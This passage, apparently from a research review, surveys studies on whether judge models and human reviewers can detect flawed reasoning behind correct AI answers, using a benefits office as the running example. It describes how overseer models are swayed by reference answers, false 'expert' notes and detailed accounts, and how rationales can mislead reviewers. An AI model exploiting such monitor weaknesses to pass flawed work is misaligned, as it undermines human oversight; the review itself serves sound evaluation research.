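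The best evaluator, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached an AUROC of 70.5% on a mixture of right and wrong answers (guessing gives 50%). But an evaluator can do fairly well on this mixture just by spotting wrong labels, because an incorrect answer always counts as incomplete. That shortcut doesn't work when all the answers are correct. The best of the eighteen evaluators on correct answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reached only 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 56.0%.

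The evaluators erred mostly by accepting incomplete warrants. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete warrants but caught about 10% of the incomplete ones among correct answers. For the response about the father who lost a leg, three judge models put the probability of a complete warrant at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98.

The study used GPT-5.6 Sol in two roles. As the first stage of the grading process, it extracted claims well enough for the final labels to agree with lawyers 87% of the time. As a judge without the reference warrant, it scored 54.6% among correct answers. Working out what the trace should have contained therefore seems harder than reading it. Some of the difficulty may also come from the benchmark's conventions, such as the one under which the contract response failed. The study did not test people without the reference, so it is unknown how well a lawyer would do under the same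 conditions.

Training helps to some extent. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the benchmark's warrant labels and called the result Warrant-RM. On correct answers to new cases, Warrant-RM scored 69.24%, while the same model trained on the same responses to predict only whether the label was right scored 58.87%. When the researchers used the human labels instead, Warrant-RM scored 66.8% and the other version scored 53.1%.

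That is an improvement, but Warrant-RM is still a weak detector. At its chosen threshold, it caught 34% of the incomplete warrants among correct answers and wrongly flagged 16% of the complete ones. When it picked the best of 16 responses to the same prompt, 60.7% of its choices had complete warrants, compared with 59.5% for the version trained on labels alone and 51.0% for random choice. The difference between the two trained versions is small enough to be chance. Warrant-RM was also trained and tested on the same four kinds of task, so an insurer could not assume that it would work on claims.

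### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the right diagnosis in 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. The model also had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to its answer. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could consult the official answer and explanation, rated these three parts.

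Of GPT-4V's roughly 169 correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease.

"Flawed" is a broad category here too. The guidelines reserved the grade "incorrect" for reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion, so flawed reasoning behind a right answer should have received "partially correct", which covers skipped steps as well as minor errors of logic. The 12.4% therefore partly measures incompleteness, much as the warrant gap does.

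The rate also depends on who does the rating. Only one physician rated each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians rate the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Weaker raters probably missed flaws, which would make 35.5% somewhat too low, although the specialties may simply differ.

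A newer study, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower rate. It sampled correct answers by GPT-5.2 to the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. A judge model, Claude Opus, labelled 220 of 238 rationales (92.4%) as faithful, 15 as partly faithful and two as unfaithful, and could not verify one. It found a false statement in only two of the 238. The word "faithful" is misleading here, since the judge saw only the text and could not tell what had produced the answer.

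Models have certainly improved, but the difference between 35.5% flawed reasoning and 7% two years later doesn't reliably measure by how much. Most of the exam questions behind the 7% figure had no image, which removes GPT-4V's main source of error. No clinician checked the labels, and a second judge model, Claude Sonnet, agreed only moderately with the first, Claude Opus (kappa = 0.42). Judge models in RGDT-Bench approved most defective warrants behind correct answers, and if Claude Opus was similarly lenient, the true rate is higher than 7%.

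Several other medical studies cannot supply a rate because they did not separately assess the reasoning behind correct answers. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, DeepSeek R1 answered 93 of 100 exam questions correctly, and the researchers analysed its reasoning only for the seven it got wrong. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* likewise classified errors only in incorrect responses. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians judged 23 of 40 GPT-4o explanations of heart tracings completely incorrect, and 20 of 37 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these figures are not limited to cases with a correct diagnosis.

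Some tests on images show that a model can be right without using the evidence it cites. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced medical images with blank ones and left the questions unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 25%, while the score for the reasoning traces fell by 30% to 51%. The models could evidently still work out some answers from the wording of the question, but could not write a well-founded justification. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model called InternVL correctly assigned a mammogram to BI-RADS category 0, which means that the patient needs further imaging, but its rationale described the breast as normal, which is category 1. In most cases in that study, though, the answer and rationale were either both right or both wrong.

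### Lucky guesses, and why the rates don't compare

*SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of a defect. The researchers tested models on questions about recordings of Southeast Asian speech, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each model's stated reasons cited something actually in the recording. A correct answer was a "lucky guess" if its reasons cited no audio evidence or pointed to a different answer. Lucky guesses made up 8.7% of correct answers for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for the regional model MERaLiON-3-10B, with lower rates for the more accurate models. The only human check on these labels was a small spot check by the researchers.

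| Study | What counts as a defect | Who judged it | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Any required rule, judgement, evidence or link that is missing or wrong | A program, after a model extracted the claims | 24.8% to 76.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | A flaw in the image description, knowledge or reasoning | Usually one physician, who could see the answer | 35.5% |
| García-Hidalgo and colleagues | A rationale rated partly faithful or unfaithful | A judge model | 7.1% |
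| Rajgarhia and colleagues | No audio evidence, or reasons that contradict the answer | A judge model | 8.7% to 26.1% |

The definition of a flawed reason can by itself change the rate by a factor of two or three. Across the three audio models combined, 15.1% of correct answers were lucky guesses, and another 9.2% had reasons that were only partly grounded in the recording. Counting the partly grounded reasons as flawed, as the GPT-4V study does, would raise the rate to 24.3%. In RGDT-Bench, counting only wrong judgements about conditions would cut the mean from 40% to roughly 12%.

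The number of possible answers also affects these rates. Rajgarhia and colleagues usually offered ten options per multiple-choice question. When they cut the options to four, accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points depending on the model, and the strongest model gained least. The medical quizzes had five options and the basketball task had two.

A benefits office therefore can't use any of these percentages for its own system. It would need to audit a sample of its own correct decisions and count false statements separately from missing grounds. From the first count it could estimate how many correct decisions were partly luck, and from the second, how many claimants received an incomplete letter.

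## Can another model tell sound reasoning from unsound?

A benefits office with thousands of rationales to audit cannot have an expert read each one, so it will want a judge model to read most of them. But Zhao and colleagues found that existing judge models rarely detect defective reasoning behind a correct label. Other experiments from 2026 help explain why, and suggest that a judge's verdict depends heavily on what it is given besides the reasoning.

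### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset, which contains 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems. Every solution ends in the right answer, but has one of four planted flaws:

- Missing premise: the researchers delete a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a number that the question no longer gives.
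- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in random order, so the solution uses results before it derives them.
- Missing reasoning: a necessary step is gone. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution goes from "40 miles remain" straight to "25 miles between the stops".
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in impressive language. In one, the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20".

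There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each. In one, the reasoning and the answer are both right, and in the other both are wrong. A grader that solves the problem itself and compares answers will do well on the controls and badly on VAIR.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions to judge only the reasoning. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. They also gave 195 US adults a smaller set of easier problems.

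| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problems | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions with right answers | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed solutions with right answers (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has the lowest VAIR score, and Claude Fable 5 has the highest. Newer models generally do better, but even Fable 5 gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions.

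People beat most of the models on VAIR, but the comparison favors people because they graded only solutions to grade-school problems. The models also graded solutions to harder problems and did worse on those. People marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 10%, so some of people's advantage over the weaker models may come from being more willing to find fault.

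All nine models did poorly at spotting missing reasoning, and people were close to chance. This may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The grading instructions mention "logical leaps", but none of the six worked examples shows one, and many teachers would forgive a pupil for not writing out 40 − 15 = 25. Failing to mark down shuffled steps is a clearer error, because one worked example is a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. GPT-5.4 still gave full marks to a shuffled solution after describing its order as "not ideal".

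Models made specifically to score reasoning did no better. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and a general scoring model called Jev. The four models graded between 42% and 68% of the VAIR solutions correctly, and between 18% and 49% of those with missing reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is the automated training described earlier, which rates a step by how often a model can continue from it to the right answer. A strong model can often reach the right answer despite a gap in the reasoning, so the training data will label the step after the gap as good.

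### Evidence that the answer sways the judge

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to answer confirmation bias, a tendency to accept reasoning because its answer is right. Their first evidence comes from the judges' written evaluations. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted these by whether the judge solved the problem first and by how it treated the flaw. Judges often worked out the answer themselves and then overlooked the flaw or made up an excuse for it. DeepSeek R1 noted that the cycling solution never mentions the 15 miles, but concluded that the student had used the figure "internally". GPT 6 Astra credited the truck solution with an equation that was not in it. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The sorting is fairly rough, as Haiku agreed with human annotators on about three quarters of 100 examples. A judge's written evaluation also may not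 reflect what produced its grade.

The researchers therefore examined the internal computations of four models with downloadable weights. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. They trained one on the activations of gpt-oss-20B at the end of each solution, before the model began its evaluation. The training cases were sound solutions that the model later accepted and flawed ones that it later rejected. The probe correctly classified 89% of new cases of the same kind, but less than half of the flawed solutions that the model accepted.

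That second result is weaker than it looks because the model's verdict matched the truth in every training case, so the probe may have learned only to predict the verdict. Such a probe would fail wherever the verdict was wrong. Another probe, trained on all the cases, including the flawed solutions that the model accepted, provides stronger evidence. It still did no better than chance on those solutions, which suggests that a probe this simple can't detect the flaws from the model's activations.

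Activation patching goes further by testing whether particular activations cause a model's output. Researchers run the model on two versions of a text, copy activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In this experiment, they took flawed solutions with correct final answers that a model had accepted, and made a second version of each with the answer raised by one. They then copied the activations for the wrong answer into the run with the right answer. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, about as often as when they changed the number in the text.

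The judges therefore accepted these solutions partly because the answer was right. But a wrong final number is itself an error, so a perfect grader would also reject the altered solution. The experiment does not show that the judges would have caught the original flaw if they had seen no answer. The study also covers only mathematics, where validity is well defined. A right label is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a right number, so a judge of benefit decisions should give it less weight, but the study did not test whether models do.

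### Judges that know the correct answer

Researchers who test judges often give them the reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested whether this helps judges check the reasoning or only the answer. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, and the researchers planted no errors in them. Physicists and other models looked for the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained an error.

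Eight judge models checked solutions for errors, first without the reference answer and then with it, when they were told it was correct. The instructions warned them that a correct answer can follow a false step. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 63.7% to 79.6% with the reference answer. But they caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop that could be due to chance.

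A program that only compared final answers with the reference would get a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this test. That is higher than the average judge's score, but the program would miss all 24 reasoning errors in responses with correct answers.

Those 24 cases provide little evidence about serious defects, because the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The other errors were in side remarks, in reasoning that the model later abandoned or repaired, or in calculations that did not affect the result.

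A second experiment gives a much clearer result. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that each wrong answer was the known correct one, changing nothing else. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 instances, a judge given no answer had found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The judges passed 98 of these when told the wrong answer was correct, but only two when given the true answer.

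Conversely, when the researchers gave the judges a false reference answer for 50 sound solutions, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge gave a specific, plausible criticism of a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

Even Fable 5, which had the best balanced accuracy without the reference, flagged only 19% of solutions with wrong answers when the false reference matched those answers, down from 83%.

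Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a reliable answer key is not irrational. But keys are often wrong. The team closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. When a panel of officials is split, a judge that knows the majority's label may also invent faults in an equally good minority argument.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

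*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. It tested five judge models, called overseers, on 19 compliance tasks and analysed 4,551 judgments. In each task, a user wants a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as price, food and service. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets them all or violates exactly one. The overseer sees the candidates and a set of customer reviews, which always include the one that reveals the violation.

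The researchers varied how the assistant explained the way it reached its recommendation. It gave no explanation, a short summary, or a detailed walk through each criterion, and a fourth version added a claim to have double-checked one criterion. For bad recommendations, this was the criterion that the restaurant violated. The overseers still rejected 99.3% to 100% of bad recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the violated criterion.

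This result does not really conflict with VAIR, however, because the study included no restaurant that was the right choice for the wrong reasons. A bad recommendation is a wrong outcome, so the test resembles the VAIR control set in which the reasoning and the answer are both wrong. The models were nearly perfect on that set too.

What the detailed accounts did was make some overseers reject good recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a judge tells flawed work from sound work. The decision criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects. If *H* is the share of flawed work it rejects and *F* the share of sound work it rejects, then

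*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge that rejects 90% of flawed work and 10% of sound work has a *d*′ of about 2.6 and a *c* of 0. Suppose it becomes more suspicious and now rejects about 96% and 22%. Its *d*′ is unchanged, but *c* has fallen to about −0.5. It is no better at telling good from bad.

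Chen and colleagues report these averages for the five overseers when the reviews did not name the restaurant they were about:

| Account of the assistant's work | Good recommendations rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

They conclude that detailed accounts made the overseers more suspicious but no less able to tell good recommendations from bad. The *d*′ figures are fragile, though, because the overseers rejected nearly every bad recommendation. The figures therefore depend on a few misses, about four in 285 judgments without an account and none with a detailed one. The overseers' stated reasons support the conclusion better. Some overseers rejected good restaurants because no review positively confirmed a criterion, and two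 of the models did so more often when the account was detailed.

The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of rejecting good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points. Naming the restaurant on each review helped all five models. At the most elaborate level, this cut Qwen's rate from 96% to 65%, but the three open-weight models still rejected more good recommendations as detail increased.

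On the study's figures, the extra suspicion that comes with a detailed account is worthwhile only if missing an error does about fifteen times as much harm as rejecting sound work. That could easily be true for triage, but probably not for restaurant tips.

The same arithmetic changes the picture in Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked judge models whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without the long reasoning trace behind each answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, and only 23% of them were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Recalculated separately for wrong and right answers, four of the judges did as follows on one set of 500 questions:

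| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with trace | Right answers rejected, without → with trace | *d*′, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that traces mislead weak judges, while strong judges can sometimes use them to spot errors. Claude's verdicts were correct more often with the trace (84%) than without it (76%). But most of these answers were wrong, so a judge can score better just by rejecting more of them, and Claude also rejected nearly half of the right answers. Sensitivity (*d*′) did not rise for any of the four judges, which suggests that the traces made the weak judge more lenient and the others mostly stricter. The small falls in *d*′ could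 be due to chance.

Traces from a stronger model were more persuasive. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the traces. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so current models that think before answering may do better.

### Filling in missing premises

Suppose a rationale reads, "Income is 1,200, which is under 1,500. Residence is 8 months. The benefit is payable." A judge with the file can find that the claimant is a student and apply the student exemption itself. It will then pass a rationale that omits the one fact the decision depends on.

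In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this gap-filling bias. In their example, a proof moves from "operational" and "dispensers" to "controlled" without citing the rule that connects them. Model judges accepted the step, but a theorem prover rejected it. One example doesn't show how common the problem is. Across their test, model judges agreed with human annotators on whole proofs 71% to 84% of the time. When a model only translated each step into formal logic and the prover checked it, agreement was 95%. Model judges also made the opposite error, for instance by rejecting a valid step that combined several inferences.

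In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested four fairly small judges, with up to 26 billion parameters, on mathematics solutions from which he had deleted a required step. The judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest judge flagged 4.7% of them, compared with 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact. Madiraju notes that he asked the judges only whether the answer follows, so passing a solution with an obvious gap is defensible. An office that wants complete rationales needs to ask the judge explicitly to check for completeness.

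Taking the majority view of several models may not help, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. The model judges also overrated the hardest part of the legal analysis, which is whether a restriction on free expression was proportionate.

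### What to show a judge

A benefits office should mark each piece of evidence in the judge's copy of the file with the person and condition it concerns. It should leave out the reference label, as in a blinded audit, so that the judge's verdict is a cleaner measure of the reasoning. An ordinary program can compare the labels. If the office wants the judge to use the reference label, it should record the judge's verdict before revealing the label. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the true answer after such a verdict, the judges flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but they also withdrew some correct objections to flawed solutions with right answers.

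It is also best not to show the judge earlier verdicts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, but still failed the work after reading a false note from an "expert" who had screened it.

Hiding the model's own label is harder to recommend. A judge has to know the label to decide whether the reasons support it, and the last sentence of a rationale usually reveals it anyway. Yeadon and colleagues also had judges read solutions one step at a time, without seeing the conclusion, and balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.4%. That setup changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether hiding the conclusion caused the drop.

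Giving the judge an independently written list of the relevant facts looks more promising. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the values an AI system enters when it operates other software, such as the vehicle ID in a car rental. When the judges could see a wrong value but not the source of the right one, they did no better than chance. The researchers then had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down the correct value and its source. With this note, the judges' AUROC rose to between 98.4% and 99.6%.

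A benefits office could do the same with the date of arrival, income and student status. A judge given a note that residence is 8 months, along with the page of the file that proves it, has a good chance of catching a rationale that uses 18 months. But the judges in that study also tended to follow text that supported a wrong value, so people should check a sample of the notes against the files.

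## Do written reasons help human reviewers catch wrong labels?

In most experiments so far, written reasons have helped people accept right answers but have done little to help them reject wrong ones. Organisations that have people check a model's decisions usually have more need of help with the wrong answers. For example, a benefits office wants its caseworker to notice that 18 months should be 8 months and stop the payment, but a fluent rationale could persuade her to approve it.

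People who graded the reasoning in VAIR marked down about three quarters of the flawed solutions, but it is harder to decide whether to trust an answer you can't work out yourself.

### Exam answers with and without reasons

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this harder task in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument, but most could not solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

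The study had five groups of 25 participants. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third also saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. The fifth saw DeepSeek-V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected |
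|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 48% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 42% |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of recall (the share of right answers accepted) and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the recall, which for traces is 2 × 60.4% − 76.0% = 44.8%. Palod and colleagues also directly report how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures give a slightly different rejection rate of 46% both with traces and with the answer alone.

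Palod and colleagues found that traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and hardly changed the acceptance of wrong ones. Participants' sensitivity (*d*′), or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.2 with the answer alone, 0.6 with traces and 0.5 with arguments on both sides. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures for traces don't support this, since traces that were only persuasive would have raised the acceptance of wrong answers too.

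Traces also did not increase false trust by the paper's own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 41.9% with traces, 40.9% with arguments on both sides and 47.3% with the answer alone. The researchers attribute the high figure for the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other conditions had equally limited knowledge.

The criticism of one-sided arguments has slightly more support. These arguments seem to have raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about four or five points, but they raised the acceptance of right answers by about three times as much.

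Still, traces did not help reviewers catch wrong answers. Suppose reviewers behaved the same way in an office where 900 of every 1,000 labels are right. They would dispute about 350 of the right labels when shown the label alone, and about 215 when shown traces too. The traces would save a lot of work, but reviewers would catch only about 45 of the 100 wrong labels either way.

Reviewers rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides, but the evidence that these arguments help is weak. With only about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 14 points even if the judgments were independent. Arguments on both sides beat the answer alone by only six or seven points. The 15-point gain from traces on right answers is just outside its margin of error. The true margins are probably wider, because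 each person made eight judgments and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

The arguments against an answer can also be rather empty. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error, without finding any in the solution. A model with access to a claimant's file could write something more useful, such as "the file gives a date of arrival 8 months ago".

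Participants were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they said it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers. The paper's figures imply that they rejected only about 16% of the wrong answers in these cases, compared with 78% when they said the trace had not helped. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

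### Format, tone and length

People do much better when the problems are within their reach and their task is to find a faulty step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats. They then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty volunteers, recruited through university classes, looked for errors and later named the format they liked best. These are the results for all six:

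| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on sound solutions | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Ordinary step-by-step trace | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Trace chosen by a majority vote of several | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan first, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

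The ordinary trace did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. The differences in false alarms are weak evidence. Each volunteer judged each format only once in this task, and some of the solutions they judged contained errors, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is a difference of about three people. The differences in finding the faulty step are much larger and more convincing, though the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats.

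In another study, people also liked traces rewritten for readers, but the rewriting did not improve their judgments. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) had a model divide its solutions into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on. They could also correct a step they thought was wrong, and the model would then redo the rest of the solution.

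Eighty online participants each checked four school mathematics problems, two of them with wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, those with the new format rated it easier to use (6.1, against 5.7 for ordinary traces) and more useful (5.8 against 5.4), and both differences were statistically significant. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, against 68% with ordinary traces. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised a wrong answer, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. When people recognised one, their feedback led to a right answer 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with ordinary traces. Neither accuracy nor the rate of successful corrections differed significantly, so the study doesn't show that the new format made people worse. Schröppel suggests that the new traces' length, about three times that of ordinary ones, may have cancelled out their benefit.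 A caseworker who reads rationales all day might reasonably value the greater ease, but the study gives no reason to expect her to catch more errors.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 online workers to each read one explanation defending a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Readers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the ordinary explanations the researchers examined from six models, though some of these steps may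 have been too obvious to need stating.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious words such as "might", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these rates seem to include explanations without errors, because readers reported errors in an average of about 58% of the flawed ones. Some of the reports that the confident tone prevented may therefore have been false alarms.

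The length of the reasoning could matter too, but the main study of it is too small to show which length is best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers and reasoning from GPT-5. In seven cases they changed only the conclusion, so the reasoning supported one answer and the last line gave the other. The professionals caught an estimated 25% of these errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. With seven wrong answers split across three lengths, each figure is based on only two or three questions, and the errors in the medium responses may have been more obvious.

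More usefully, the study found that the professionals often missed a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning directly above it. They worked in fields such as finance, consulting and health care, and many made analytical decisions in their jobs. An office should not rely on a careful reader to notice when a rationale supports "payable" but the label is "not payable". An automatic format check can compare the rationale with the label.

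### Doctors and moderators

Specialists have an advantage over most of these participants because they can compare the stated reasons with what they know. They may also be better at ignoring bad advice, though wrong labels can still make them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

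The best evidence that reasons help specialists comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

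The step-by-step reasoning didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, although Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to better detection of the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only brief text around it did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether that text was correct. The comparison is limited because the step-by-step condition included only four wrong diagnoses.

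Part of the gain came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they could read the reasoning. The advantage over the bare diagnosis remained significant after adjusting for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But on the cases where the model did equally well or badly in every format, the figures were 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. The reasoning probably helped somewhat, mainly by giving radiologists good grounds to accept correct diagnoses.

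The study provides much stronger evidence against the list of five. When the first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. Showing reviewers alternatives may therefore not make them more critical.

Cited sources can both help doctors and mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

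Whether a source seemed to support the AI's answer made a large difference:

| Situation | No source seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The physicians were sensible to give weight to the sources, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supportive source, compared with 66% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI, physicians who had been right often switched to that answer. The experiment can't establish that the sources caused these switches, because every physician saw sources, and one who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been quicker to call a source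 supportive. Chanda and colleagues also had only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the AI wrong.

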